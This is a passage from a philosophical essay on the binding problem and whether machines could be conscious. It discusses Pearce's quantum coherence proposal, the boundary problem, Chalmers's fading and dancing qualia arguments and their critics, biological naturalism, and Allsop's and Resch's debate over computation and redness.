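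Pearce argues that if neurons were the separate cells that textbooks describe, they could not produce a mind, even by firing in step or exchanging signals. In his analogy, if many people felt a pinprick at the same moment, no giant mind would be in agony, even if they were all in radio contact. He draws the same conclusion about digital computers. In Vinding's *Conversation with David Pearce about digital sentience and the binding problem*, Pearce says that they are zombies if their logic gates have no experience. If the gates do have micro-experiences, he thinks these make no difference to how a program runs, and the computer is still only an aggregate.

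Pearce thinks that quantum coherence binds experiences. A quantum system can be in a superposition, a weighted combination of states that we would normally consider alternatives, such as an electron taking one path and the same electron taking another. The superposition is coherent while these states keep a definite relation to one another and can interfere. Pearce suggests that when you see a chair, the neurons that register its edges and colours are briefly in a coherent superposition, which is a single state rather than a collection of separate ones.

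Quantum mechanics does allow wholes like this. Suppose that two neurons can each be silent (0) or firing (1), and that each has a quantum state of its own. We can give the first neuron weights *a* and *b* for 0 and 1, and the second neuron weights *c* and *d*. The pair then has these weights:

| Both silent (00) | Only the second fires (01) | Only the first fires (10) | Both fire (11) |
|---|---|---|---|
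| *ac* | *ad* | *bc* | *bd* |

Quantum mechanics also allows a state in which 00 and 11 have equal weights and the other two have none. If two separate states produced it, *ad* would have to be zero, so *a* or *d* would be zero. But then *ac* or *bd* would also be zero, and 00 and 11 could not both have weight. No pair of separate states gives this joint state, so physicists call the two neurons entangled.

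So James was wrong if he thought that nature contains only parts. But Pearce needs entanglement, not just superposition. To see something red and round, you need redness and roundness together, whereas a superposition combines alternatives. If the neurons for red and round both fire, the pair is in state 11, which separates into one state for each neuron. Pearce also has to assume that an entangled state is felt as one experience, which the mathematics does not imply.

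The best-known objection is that coherence would not last long enough in the brain. Heat and collisions quickly destroy coherence in large systems, a process called decoherence. Max Tegmark calculated how long coherence could last in the brain structures proposed as the basis of consciousness. The physicist Henry Stapp's *Decoherence, Quantum Zeno Effect, and the Efficacy of Mental Effort* gives Tegmark's result as between 10⁻¹³ and 10⁻²⁰ seconds. A nerve impulse lasts about a thousandth of a second, at least ten billion times longer. Tegmark concluded that classical physics is enough to understand how the brain relates to the mind.

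Other physicists have questioned this conclusion more than the numbers behind it. Stapp designed his quantum theory of mind so that it does not need lasting coherence. In *Indispensable Role of Quantum Theory in the Brain Dynamics*, Kurita argues that decoherence alone does not make a system classical, but agrees that neural networks cannot work as quantum computers. *Quantum Models of Mind* reports a mistake in one published criticism of Tegmark's calculation.

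Pearce accepts the numbers but draws the opposite conclusion. He suggests that a mind is a rapid sequence of coherent states, with between 10¹³ and more than 10²⁰ "frames" per second. We would not notice the gaps, just as we do not notice them in a film with 24 frames per second. But a film looks continuous only to a viewer whose brain responds slowly, and if each frame of a mind is a complete experience, there is no slower viewer to blend the frames. Pearce says that he is explaining only the unity of experience at a moment, but he still has to explain why the moments seem so long.

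Sleep is a further problem. Pearce says that neurons behave as separate classical objects in dreamless sleep, when there is no mind. But a sleeping brain is almost as warm as a waking one and just as wet, so collisions should destroy coherence about equally fast in both. He could say that sleeping brains have coherent states that represent nothing, but then the difference between sleep and waking would depend on what the neurons represent rather than on whether they are coherent.

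### Looking for interference

Pearce says what would prove him wrong, which is unusual for a theory of this kind. He proposes an experiment in three steps:

1. Grow a network of neurons in a dish and train it to recognise several different inputs.
2. Record which neurons fire together for each input.
3. Look for interference among those neurons over extremely short times, as physicists do when they send molecules through a grating.

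Pearce predicts interference that involves exactly the neurons that fire together. He is wrong if there is no interference, which would mean that quantum superposition breaks down at this scale. He is also wrong if the interference bears no relation to those neurons, since it would then be only noise.

Nobody can do this experiment yet. Pearce cites interference in molecules of 60 or 70 carbon atoms, and later experiments have used larger particles, but these are still far smaller than a neuron. Physicists can cool a molecule to protect its coherence, but a neuron has to stay warm to work. A positive result would be very surprising, and neuroscientists would have to take quantum states in the brain seriously. But it would show only that the physical states match what the neurons represent, not that the network in the dish felt anything or that coherence combined smaller experiences into a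 single one.

Pearce also needs to say where one mind ends. Decoherence spreads entanglement to the surroundings rather than removing it, so neurons become entangled with nearby water and ions, and these with everything they touch. Pearce acknowledges that a looser coherence survives in the state of the whole universe, but says the universe is not a mind. Since coherence usually fades gradually, he has no obvious place to put the boundary.

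### What ends an experience?

Gregg Rosenberg described this difficulty in detail in 1998 as the boundary problem. Once something joins small experiences into a large one, why does the joining stop at a person? Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *Don't forget the boundary problem!*, divide it into five questions:

- Why does experience have a sharp edge, so that a thing is either in it or not?
- Why are you not one of the smaller systems inside your brain?
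- Why are you not a larger system, such as a choir or a city?
- Why can you not share the experiences of the person next to you?
- Why does the boundary stay roughly the same from one moment to the next?

The boundary problem is especially hard for people who think that the brain's electromagnetic field binds experience. Neurons' electrical activity produces this field, and Johnjoe McFadden has proposed that consciousness depends on the information integrated in it. The idea is attractive because a field seems to be one thing, even though neurons are many. *Don't forget the boundary problem!* cites evidence that electric fields in the brain influence when neurons fire, so the field is not just a by-product. In *Are Qualia Computations or Substances?*, Jones and LaRock argue that intrinsic qualities such as pain may be neural substances, including the field, rather than computations. *The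 goo that binds us* claims that the properties of these fields solve every aspect of the binding problem.

But if being part of one field were enough, everything would belong to a single experience, because electromagnetic fields have no edges. Field theorists often answer that the brain's field weakens rapidly with distance. If it falls with the cube of distance, it is a thousand times weaker at ten times the distance, but never zero. As Gómez-Emilsson and Percy report, McFadden has also argued that the conductive fluid around the brain screens out external fields. Such screening could explain why brains do not merge, but not why each contains only one subject.

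Gómez-Emilsson and Percy's own solution uses topology, the study of features that survive stretching and bending, such as the hole in a ring. Magnetic field lines almost always form closed loops, and physicists have made light whose field lines form knots. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that the brain's electromagnetic field may briefly form closed pockets from which energy in a certain range of wavelengths cannot escape, and that each pocket would be a subject. Observers moving at different speeds would agree on whether a pocket is closed, but they might disagree on whether two neurons fired simultaneously.

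Your own experience might then occupy a pocket several centimetres across that lasts a few milliseconds. Other pockets would have experiences too, but only one would include the activity of your short-term memory, which links each pocket to the next. This proposal offers an answer to all five questions, but nobody has found such pockets in a brain, and its claim that a pocket is a subject is an axiom. A pocket that blocks only some wavelengths is also less isolated than a sharp boundary seems to require.

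### Can independent cells form a whole?

Gómez-Emilsson, in *Fixed Buckets Can't (Phenomenally) Bind*, argues that many systems cannot contain a conscious whole of any size. His main example is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a cell that is on stays on only if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on only if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five cells that reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps. But each cell's next state depends only on its own state and its neighbours', so we could predict the whole grid without noticing that anything moves across it.

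The argument runs like this:

1. In such a system, the units (the "buckets") and the range of each rule are fixed in advance.
2. The behaviour of any group of units is just the combined behaviour of its members.
3. So any unity that a group has exists only in an observer's description.
4. A conscious subject's unity does not depend on an observer.
5. So no group of units in such a system is a conscious subject.

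He applies this to the grid of logic gates that IIT counts as conscious. The gates affect one another, but that doesn't make them one thing, just as two meshed gears remain two gears. If a measure of integration assigns a high value to the whole grid, he takes this as a sign that the measure captures something other than real unity.

The third step is the weak one. Even if gliders are only convenient descriptions, whether one gate affects another is a fact about the grid, and so is whether a cut would change how the grid behaves. An IIT theorist can say that a whole is just a set of parts with the right causal relations. Rejecting this because the parts existed first assumes that causal relations can never make a whole, which is the point in dispute. The argument works against someone who thinks a whole must do something its parts do not, but IIT's defenders never agreed to that.

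Gómez-Emilsson also objects that IIT needs an outside judge to compare all the possible groups and find the one with the most integration. But a group can be the most integrated without anyone measuring it, just as a mountain can be the highest in its range. His more serious objection is that being the most integrated group makes no difference to what the system does. The gates would follow the same rules whichever group was the most integrated, so it is hard to see how evolution could have selected for this property, or how it could lead anyone to talk about their experience.

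His alternative is a toy model made of nodes with one-way connections. A group counts as a whole if you can get from any member to any other by following the connections. If A affects B, B affects C and C affects A, the three form a whole. If C also affects D, but D affects nothing, D stays outside. Each group then settles into a joint state, other groups respond only to that state, and the connections change before the next round.

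The model's boundaries are objective, but they come from causal relations among nodes that already exist. IIT also requires signals to return, so it would rule out many of the same groups. The model adds a rule that makes each group act as a unit. If nature had rules like these, wholes would affect what happens. Gómez-Emilsson does not claim to know which physical systems follow such rules.

He admits that classical fields do not form real wholes. A change in an electromagnetic field at one place affects another place only by travelling through the space between them, so we can break the field down into local events, as we can a soap bubble or a large standing wave. This undermines the closed pockets he proposed with Percy. In that paper, they said that local interactions completely determine a pocket, and compared it to a traffic jam, which consists only of cars but limits how fast each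 one can go. By the standard of the later argument, a traffic jam is no more a real whole than a glider is. If a pocket can still be a subject because of how its parts constrain one another, a grid of gates might be one too.

He looks to quantum physics for a solution. In the Aharonov–Bohm effect, an electron travels around a coil that contains a magnetic field. The field is zero everywhere along the electron's path, yet the electron's interference pattern depends on the field inside the coil. So a description of the field at each point on the path leaves out something that affects the result. This is evidence that physics is not a Game of Life with very small cells, but it is not evidence that a region of the brain forms a whole, let alone a felt one. A reader of the essay objected that it skips many levels between quantum topology and minds.

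Another reader asked what would happen if a system of fixed cells simulated one that contained real wholes. Gómez-Emilsson answered that the simulation would have to pause everything else while each whole settled into its joint state. It would take longer as the wholes grew, he said, and evolution would be unlikely to produce it. None of this shows that the simulation would feel nothing. His better answer was that the simulation would still have the causal structure of its cells, and that only an outside observer would know which of its many small steps to count as one. A functionalist would reply that this does not matter if the simulation preserves the right functional organisation.

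## The brain rebuilt from chips

The best-known reason to think that the right functional organisation is enough for a simulation to feel something comes from a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons with silicon chips, one at a time. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argues that the person's experience would stay exactly the same, because the alternatives are much harder to believe.

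### Organisational invariance

Chalmers describes a system's functional organisation by listing how many components it has, how many states each can be in, how those states depend on earlier states and outside inputs, and how the system's outputs depend on its states. The material does not matter, as with the two-state machine that tracks whether the number of 1s is odd or even.

We can describe the same system coarsely or finely. Treating a brain as just two components, its left and right hemispheres, would leave out nearly everything it does. Chalmers requires a description fine enough to determine how the system would behave in any situation. For a brain, he expects that describing every neuron would be enough. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share an organisation at this level and are in corresponding states. Even if your twin's brain had the same organisation as yours, she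 would not be your isomorph while she was asleep and you were awake.

The principle of organisational invariance is that every functional isomorph of a conscious system has exactly the same kind of experiences as that system. The principle would be false if an isomorph of you felt nothing (absent qualia) or had different experiences from yours, such as seeing blue where you see red (inverted qualia). Chalmers has a separate argument against each possibility.

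### Fading qualia

The fading qualia argument is meant to show that your isomorph would feel something:

1. Suppose that Robot, a functional isomorph of you made of silicon, feels nothing.
2. We can get from you to Robot by replacing your neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every input as the neurons did.
3. Your functional organisation stays the same throughout, so your behaviour does too.
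4. Since Robot feels nothing, your experience must disappear along the way, either suddenly or gradually.
5. It is very unlikely to disappear suddenly, because then replacing one neuron, or even a few molecules inside it, could remove a whole field of experience.
6. If it disappears gradually, there must be a stage at which you are conscious and thinking normally but wrong about nearly everything you feel.
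7. This is very unlikely too.
8. So Robot probably has experiences.

Chalmers calls the person at the intermediate stage Joe and imagines him at a basketball game. Joe exclaims about the bright red and yellow uniforms but sees only tepid pink and murky brown. He might complain about the noise when he hears only a distant rumble.

Chalmers accepts that experience could fade gradually, as it does when we fall asleep, so his argument doesn't rely on tiny changes never adding up to a large one. But a person who is falling asleep also thinks and acts differently, whereas Joe's thinking and behaviour have not changed at all.

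This argument does not rule out inverted qualia. If Robot saw blue where you see red, the people in between might see shades of purple. They could still be right about how vivid their experiences were and which colours looked different.

### Dancing qualia

The dancing qualia argument is meant to show that your isomorph's experiences would also be the same as yours:

1. Suppose that your silicon isomorph sees blue where you see red.
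2. Consider the stages at which 10 per cent of your brain has been replaced, then 20 per cent, and so on. Ten steps are too few to get from red to blue without at least one noticeable difference.
3. So there are two systems that differ in only a tenth of their parts but have noticeably different experiences. Suppose that you are one of them and Bill is the other.
4. Surgeons copy the silicon circuit that makes Bill different from you and install it in your head as a backup. A switch determines whether this circuit or your own neurons communicate with the rest of your brain.
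5. Flipping the switch makes you physically like Bill in every way that matters, so an apple that looked red to you now looks blue. Flipping it back makes the apple look red again.
6. But the two circuits do the same job, so you carry on as if nobody had touched the switch, and you notice nothing.
7. It is extremely unlikely that a rational person who was paying attention could miss such a change.
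8. So your silicon isomorph probably sees red, as you do.

Chalmers thinks this argument also works against absent qualia, since the same switch could make your experience alternate between vivid and faint. He finds an unnoticed sudden change even harder to accept than Joe's gradual loss.

Chalmers admits that the argument has some gaps. If the two systems differed by half a brain, flipping the switch might create a new person, who would have no reason to notice a change. He therefore limits the difference to a tenth of the brain, but the experiences of isomorphs could still differ by an amount small enough for ten unnoticeable steps to cover. A chip that runs much faster than a neuron also can't just take its place, so a difference in speed might in principle change experience. He considers these possibilities too arbitrary to be likely.

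### How much follows?

If both arguments succeed, any system with the same fine-grained organisation as a conscious brain has the same experiences. Chalmers presents this as a law of nature. He accepts that we can, without contradiction, imagine such a system feeling nothing, just as we can imagine a world with different laws of gravity. His arguments do not show that experience is nothing more than functional organisation, and they do not explain why the two go together.

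The arguments also start from a system that we already know is conscious. If you replaced a thermostat's metal strip with an equivalent chip, the principle would imply that the thermostat felt whatever it felt before, which could be nothing. And the principle does not identify the smallest organisation that is enough for experience. Replacing every neuron with a chip, including those in the cerebellum, might preserve your experience, but we would not learn how many of the chips you could do without.

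Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that organisational invariance is compatible with every conscious system being made of neurons and similar cells. The laws of nature might prevent any other material from having the right organisation. The principle would still be true, but there would be no conscious silicon brains.

### Could Joe be so wrong?

The fading qualia argument depends on the claim that Joe is unlikely to misjudge his experience so badly. People do sometimes make mistakes of this kind, such as blind patients who insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that these patients have damaged reasoning, while Joe reasons as well as you do.

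Searle suggested that someone in Joe's position might realise he was going blind and want to cry out, but hear his own voice calmly describing a red object instead. Chalmers replies that nothing in Joe's brain could correspond to this horror. The remaining neurons work as they did before, and the chips do what the neurons they replaced would have done. Unless beliefs can change without any change in how the brain works, Joe must believe that everything is normal.

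This is a good reply to Searle, but it makes Joe's mistake less surprising. If his beliefs depend only on his functional organisation, they will stay the same whether or not his experience fades. A fuel gauge is usually right because the fuel in the tank moves the needle. If a hidden motor moved the needle in the same way, the gauge could be wrong even though no part of it was broken. Similarly, someone who thinks experience depends on neurons can say that Joe's experiences used to help cause his beliefs about them, and that the chips now cause the same beliefs without the experiences.

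Chalmers can reply that we have never found a rational, attentive person who was this wrong about everything they felt. That's true, but everyone we have observed was made of neurons, so we don't know whether people's beliefs about their experience would stay accurate if chips replaced those neurons. Someone who doesn't trust Robot's claims to be conscious also has little reason to trust Joe's. The argument still shows that such a person has to accept something strange, but that may not be enough to change their mind.

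### Could you miss the switch?

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth endorses a similar objection from the philosopher Ned Block. If experience depends on what the brain is made of, replacing neurons would change the experience, so assuming that nothing would change begs the question. Seth adds that the person's experience could change without their noticing, and cites Simons and Levin's research on change blindness, the tendency to overlook large changes in a scene.

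Change blindness is only a partial answer to Chalmers, because he imagines that you are paying full attention to the apple when its colour changes. Schwitzgebel (2010) objects more directly in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*. He sees nothing absurd in supposing that introspection would miss a real change in experience if the signals reaching the front of the brain stayed exactly the same. To notice a change, you have to compare what you see with what you remember, and the switch alters neither the memory nor the result of the comparison.

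Chalmers replies to this kind of objection by pointing out that the molecules in your brain change constantly while your neurons keep doing the same jobs. If experience depended on such details, the colours you see might be changing right now without your noticing. We dismiss this idea because we assume that an attentive person would notice a large change in experience. Anyone who gives up this assumption to defend the possibility of inverted qualia loses an obvious reason for thinking that their own experience is stable.

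But someone who thinks consciousness depends on biology can argue that a neuron stays alive and works by the same chemistry when one of its water molecules is swapped for another, whereas a chip that replaces the neuron is not alive and works differently. Chalmers claims that we can draw a principled line only at functional organisation, but the line between living cells and chips does not seem arbitrary either. It might still be the wrong line, since nobody has shown that it matters to experience.

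Performing the experiment wouldn't settle the matter. Chalmers predicts that he would report an unchanging red and become even more convinced of his view. His opponents would predict the same report, because both circuits send the same signals to the parts of the brain that control speech.

### Can a chip do a neuron's job?

Both arguments assume that a chip could do everything that matters in a neuron. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that replacing living parts with silicon would change how the brain worked and how the person behaved. If he is right, Joe's behaviour could not stay the same while his experience faded.

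Seth describes several reasons to doubt that a chip could do everything a neuron does. The philosopher Rosa Cao points out that nitric oxide, which neurons use for signalling, passes freely through cell membranes, so a chip would have to detect it in an impractically large number of places. Some neurons may also fire partly to prevent a build-up of harmful chemicals. Their signals would then depend on how well they were keeping themselves alive, which a chip doesn't have to do.

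*Does neural computation feel like something?* argues that two materials may carry out the same computation within a narrow range of conditions, such as temperature and acidity, but behave differently outside it. If you tend to slur your words after drinking wine, a functional isomorph of you must do so too, so its chips must react to alcohol as neurons do, or at least calculate how neurons would react.

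A defender of Chalmers can add such things to the chip, which could estimate how much harmful material a neuron would have built up and fire when the neuron would have fired. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* points out that a simulated process can perform a similar function to a physically different biological one, so the physical difference alone does not show that biology is necessary. Chalmers says that if other brain cells, such as glial cells, do relevant work, we should replace those too. If silicon can't copy a brain's organisation at all, the principle doesn't apply to silicon, but that doesn't make it false.

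This protects the principle, but the more detail the copy needs, the less we can infer from the principle about machines. Almost everyone would accept that an atom-for-atom copy of your brain would feel what you feel. The interesting claim is that we could leave out much of the biology and still preserve experience. Chandaria and colleagues likewise think much of the disagreement about consciousness is about which level of detail matters.

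Seth also objects to imagining that a perfect chip exists. He thinks that if the laws of nature rule out such a chip, imagining one can teach us little about the actual world. This is a reasonable objection to an argument about natural laws, but it does not show that such chips are impossible. Seth himself says that these considerations make silicon brains less plausible without ruling them out.

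Experiments may help settle how much detail a copy of a brain would need. Researchers have developed ways to test whether a high-level description of a system contains everything that helps predict its future at that level. Computers are designed to meet this standard, so programmers can usually ignore the physics of transistors. Brains might not meet it, and even electronic hardware doesn't always. When Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to design circuits on reconfigurable chips, some of them worked only at certain room temperatures. If a description of every neuron could predict everything a brain does, Chalmers's chips would be much more believable. We would still have to decide whether a copy that did everything the original brain does would also have the same experiences.

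### The nation of China

Block had attacked functionalism in 1978 with a more extravagant example. He imagined the people of China together reproducing the functional organisation of a brain, perhaps using radios to exchange signals with one another and with a body they controlled. He found it bizarre to suppose that this would create a further mind, with experiences that belonged to none of the individual people.

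Chalmers replies that it seems equally strange for a hundred billion neurons to produce experience, yet they do. Our intuitions are therefore a poor guide to which systems are conscious. His reply shows that strangeness alone doesn't refute functionalism. But each of us knows from our own case that a brain can come with experience, and nobody knows this about a nation.

He also extends the fading qualia argument to Block's example. Tiny people could replace your neurons one at a time and do the same jobs, or people of normal size could do so using radios. If experience faded as they took over, someone like Joe would again be wrong about nearly everything he felt. So anyone who accepts the argument for chips should probably accept it for people too.

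The real population of China would simulate a brain very slowly. If about a billion people shared the work of a hundred billion neurons, each person would handle a hundred. If each neuron took one second to update, and each update covered a millisecond of brain activity, simulating one second of brain activity would take more than a day. Chalmers doubts that speed matters to experience, but the case for experience in a system this slow depends heavily on the assumption that it doesn't.

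Chalmers then imagines the tiny people gradually taking over one another's jobs, until one person does all the work and keeps written records of every component's state. If these records preserve the causal organisation of your brain, he thinks the whole system has your experiences, although the person doing the work does not. A defender of IIT could accept a brain made of separate chips but object that one person updating records has a very different causal structure.

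### Does consciousness need life?

Several people who think consciousness depends on biology have recently tried to explain why the brain's material might matter. Seth defends a version of biological naturalism in which only living systems can be conscious, though not all of them need be. He thinks perception consists of the brain's predictions about what causes its sensory signals, and the brain corrects these predictions when they are wrong. The brain also predicts the state of the body in order to regulate it, and Seth connects this with emotions, which feel good or bad. Even a single cell has to keep regulating and rebuilding itself, so there may be no level at which the processes that keep an organism alive are separate from its mental processes.

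Seth suggests that the simplest experience might be a shapeless feeling of being alive. This fits the idea that human experience developed because it helped our ancestors survive, but it does not show that every possible experience has to involve survival. He also allows that living systems might be made of something other than the carbon-based materials of life on Earth.

His view comes in weak and strong versions, which conflict with different steps of Chalmers's argument. On the weak version, experience depends on functional organisation, but only living things can have the right kind. Someone who holds it can accept organisational invariance but deny that ordinary chips could replace neurons without changing the brain's organisation. On the strong version, the biological material itself matters, so an isomorph made of something else might feel nothing, and a person could lose experience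 without noticing.

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru's biological computationalism is closer to the weak version. Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026) describes the brain's computation as a mix of separate events, such as nerve impulses, and continuous changes in voltage and chemistry. On this account, the need to save energy shapes the whole process, and activity inside cells and activity across networks affect each other. Milinkovic and Aru conclude that the brain's algorithm, unlike a computer program, cannot be separated from the material that carries it out. They therefore deny that replacing neurons with conventional chips would preserve the relevant organisation, but leave open whether a new kind of machine could have it.

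Milinkovic and Aru hold that the brain's actual physical processes, including its voltages and chemistry, do its computing. A computer could simulate these processes, but on their view it would not be computing as the brain does, which makes it harder to argue that a program on an ordinary computer could be conscious. Their view does not refute organisational invariance, since Chalmers would say that the voltages and chemistry belong in a sufficiently detailed description.

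Block's recent position is closer to the strong version. In 2025 he asked in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* whether only "meat machines" can be conscious. Functionalists define a mental state by its role, whatever fills that role, but Block thinks consciousness might also depend on what fills it. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* describes views of this kind as allowing that specific biological mechanisms below the level of computation may matter. So experience might change even if a chip filled a neuron's role perfectly. Block can accept that the person would not notice, but he still needs to identify which mechanisms matter and why.

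Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, argue that consciousness requires metabolism. A living body continually produces and maintains its own parts, and they argue that this gives it a stake in what happens to it. Hunger matters to an animal because the animal could die, while nothing matters in the same way to a robot that engineers built and maintain. They reject organisational invariance itself, saying explicitly that a system without a metabolism could have the same causal organisation as one with a metabolism, and that this alone would not make it conscious.

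Bishop and Nasuto also argue that a system's parts either form a completely self-producing whole or do not, with nothing in between. This could help them answer the objection that experience is unlikely to disappear suddenly. Chalmers objected that any particular stopping point would be arbitrary, but they could say that experience ends when the person's parts no longer produce and maintain one another.

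It is hard to say when this would happen. Cochlear implants do some of the work of lost cells in the ear, and the body neither produces nor maintains them, yet the people who use them are conscious. Bishop and Nasuto could reply that an implant is not part of the self-producing whole. But Chalmers's chips are not part of it either, and the rest of the body could keep producing and maintaining itself after chips had replaced every neuron. If they think consciousness also needs a living brain, they would have to say how much of the brain must be alive, and what a person would feel as the living part shrank.

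## The CPU register

Chalmers's replacement chips would all work at the same time, as neurons do. An ordinary computer that simulated a brain would instead fetch a few numbers, combine them, store the result and fetch the next few. Brent Allsop, who has argued about consciousness on internet mailing lists since the 1990s, thinks this difference matters because an experience joins many qualities at once, while a processor can join only the contents of a few registers.

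### Adding 5 and 3

A register is a small store where a processor keeps the numbers it is working on. Carlini's *A Simple CPU on the Game of Life* describes a tiny processor made entirely of patterns in Conway's Game of Life. It has 16 four-bit registers and a circuit that does the arithmetic.

Suppose that one register holds 0101, which is 5 in binary, and another holds 0011, which is 3. An adding circuit works from right to left and carries a 1 whenever a column comes to 2 or more:

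| Column | First register | Second register | Carry in | Output | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rightmost | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second from right | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Third from right | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Leftmost | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The sum is 1000, or 8. Its leftmost bit is 1, although both registers have a 0 in that column, because the carries moved across from the right. If the rightmost bit of either register had been 0, the sum would have been 0111, and all four output bits would have changed. So during this operation, every output bit depends on both registers.

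The registers are connected, but only in a limited way. They do not affect each other while they are only storing numbers, and signals in the adding circuit travel only forward. A processor can even add two registers without combining them in a single step. Carlini gives a short program that repeatedly subtracts 1 from one register and adds 1 to the other until the first reaches 0. The numbers 3 and 5 become 2 and 6, then 1 and 7, then 0 and 8, and each instruction changes only one register.

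### Three systems that say "red"

Allsop's papers have had only light review, and the replies to them are mostly emails, so the arguments on both sides are rougher than those in the academic literature. His basic idea has hardly changed since *The copy paradox* (Allsop, 1997), where he pointed out that a state of a transistor can represent the word "stop", and so can the colour red.

Allsop (2023), in *Physicists Don't Yet Understand Color Qualities*, imagines a device between the retina and the optic nerve that converts the signal for red into the signal for green. A strawberry now looks green, although neither the strawberry nor the light has changed. Allsop concludes that redness is a quality of our knowledge of the strawberry, and that something in the brain behaves as it does because it has this quality. His example is glutamate, a chemical that neurons use to signal to one another.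 He admits that the example is probably too simple, but it is easy to test, because a single person who experienced redness without glutamate would refute it.

In 2022, Allsop illustrated his view on the mailing list extropy-chat with a picture of three systems that can all say a strawberry is red. Resch (2022), in *Is Artificial Life Conscious?*, quotes his account of how they would differ if someone asked what redness is like for them:

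| System | What it uses to represent red things | Its answer |
|---|---|---|
| First | Redness | "My redness is like your redness." |
| Second | Greenness | "My redness is like your greenness." |
| Third | The word "red" | It needs a definition to know what the word means. |

The third system works like a computer, where +5 volts or a hole in paper can stand for a 1. Allsop says that we therefore need a dictionary to know what each physical state means, but that redness needs none because it is "just a fact".

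This confuses having a quality with representing something. An adding circuit's gates respond to +5 volts without looking up what it means. Only someone who wants to know what the circuit's states stand for needs a dictionary. They would need one for redness too, since Allsop's second system uses greenness to represent strawberries. If redness is an intrinsic quality, what it feels like needs no definition, but what it stands for still depends on how the system uses it.

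### Joining every point at once

Allsop defines consciousness as computationally bound intrinsic qualities. He uses "computationally bound" to mean roughly that a system can compare each piece of its knowledge with the rest. When you look at a strawberry, you are aware of how each spot of colour compares with the others and where it is relative to them. A processor could examine the same strawberry pixel by pixel very quickly, but its registers would hold only a few pixels at any moment.

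Doing more at once takes more hardware. A circuit that compared every pair of pixels in a 1,000-pixel picture simultaneously would need 499,500 comparators, one for each pair. Allsop suggests that the brain avoids needing so much hardware by representing colours in a standing wave, a pattern that vibrates without moving along, in its electromagnetic field. Every point in the wave might then be joined to every other with far fewer components. Several other theories also connect experience with the brain's field, and this one has the same problem of explaining where the experience would end.

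He doesn't estimate how much hardware a standing wave would save. The mechanism is also incomplete. Waves in an electromagnetic field normally add together and pass through one another, so something else, presumably the neurons, would have to respond to the combined wave before the brain could use any comparison.

Even if the wave were very efficient, that would not show that it felt anything. A plucked guitar string also supports a standing wave, and pressing it at one point changes how the whole string vibrates. The string joins its parts efficiently and all at once, yet hardly anyone thinks it has experiences. Efficiency might explain why evolution would favour such a mechanism in brains, but only if we already had some reason to think the mechanism produces experience.

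Resch instead replies that an ordinary processor spreads a computation over more time and less space than a brain does. Neither does everything at a single point or in a single instant, so he sees no binding in either beyond what the logical operation requires. This is a good answer if Allsop means that the parts of an experience must be joined instantaneously, since even a field takes time to carry an influence across the brain. But it assumes that the unity of an experience is only the logical connection between its parts, which Allsop denies.

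### What computational equivalence proves

Resch's main argument starts from the Church–Turing thesis, which says that a simple idealised computer called a Turing machine can compute anything that any step-by-step procedure can. A standing wave could therefore not compute anything that a processor cannot, given enough time and memory. Resch adds that all reasonable computers are thought to be able to simulate one another with only a polynomial slowdown, although quantum computers seem to be an exception. (A polynomial slowdown can still be large. If the time needed were squared, a million steps would become a trillion.)

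He concludes that two computationally equivalent systems behave the same way and must have the same experiences. Otherwise, a person's qualities could switch back and forth without the person noticing, as in Chalmers's dancing qualia argument.

Two computers are computationally equivalent in a weak sense if each could run any program the other can, and in a strong sense if they are running the same program. Allsop accepts that his three systems are weakly equivalent, but even Resch thinks these systems would have different experiences, because they process information differently. Resch therefore needs them to be strongly equivalent. Even strong equivalence implies the same experiences only if an attentive person would notice a large change in experience. Schwitzgebel rejects that premise, and nothing in the theory of computation supports it.

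But Allsop accepts it. In a reply to Resch in *The relevance of glutamate in color experience*, Allsop (2022) says that any system with real redness must be able to report when its redness changes. He therefore predicts that the surgeons in Chalmers's thought experiment would fail. As soon as they replaced the first bit of whatever has the redness, the person would say that something looked different.

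This makes his view easier to test than Block's, which allows that a person might lose an experience without noticing. Allsop (2010) says in *Representational Qualia Theory* that he will be proved wrong if the same qualities can exist in software whatever hardware it runs on. If people with replacement chips kept reporting normal colours, his prediction about their reports would be false.

### Does redness need new physics?

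Resch (2022), in *The relevance of glutamate in color experience*, replies that Allsop's prediction requires a new kind of physics. All known physical laws are computable, he says, so a computer could in principle work out when any neuron would fire, and a chip could then fire at the same moment. For the replacement to fail, neurons would have to depend on undiscovered laws that no computer could follow. Resch thinks we must choose between these options:

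- Qualities are simple, but physics contains uncomputable laws that affect whether neurons fire.
- Physics is computable, but even a simple quality such as redness depends on a complex organisation.

He prefers the view that qualities are complex. Biologists once explained life by a life force and later explained it by how living matter is organised, and he expects redness to have a similar explanation. He also quotes Chalmers's explanation of why people talk about qualities, because it suggests that redness could seem simple even if it isn't.

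Resch asks whether he has missed a third possibility, and he has missed the view, going back to Russell, that redness could be part of the intrinsic nature of something whose behaviour follows ordinary, computable laws. Qualities would then be simple without any new physics. But a chip could behave in the same way without the redness, and the person might not notice the difference. Allsop can't accept this view because he insists the person would notice.

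A failed replacement would not prove that physics is uncomputable either. Engineers might be unable to build a chip that detects all the chemicals a neuron responds to, as Cao's point about nitric oxide suggests. That would be a practical obstacle, so it would not support Allsop's claim that replacement is impossible in principle.

### The glutamate detector

An earlier exchange shows the difficulty more clearly. Papaioannou (2017), in *Do digital computers feel?*, quotes an example in which Allsop imagines a neuron that compares two chemical inputs. It fires when both inputs are glutamate, and it does not fire when one is glutamate and the other is glycine. (Allsop calls this an XOR gate, but an XOR gate turns on when its inputs differ.) Surgeons then replace parts of the system:

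1. They replace one of the neurons that supply the chemicals with a silicon device. Where the neuron released glutamate, the device produces a positive voltage.
2. They add a translator that releases real glutamate whenever it receives this voltage, so the comparing neuron works as before.
3. They replace the comparing neuron with a chip that compares voltages. A second translator now turns glutamate from the remaining neuron into a voltage for the chip.

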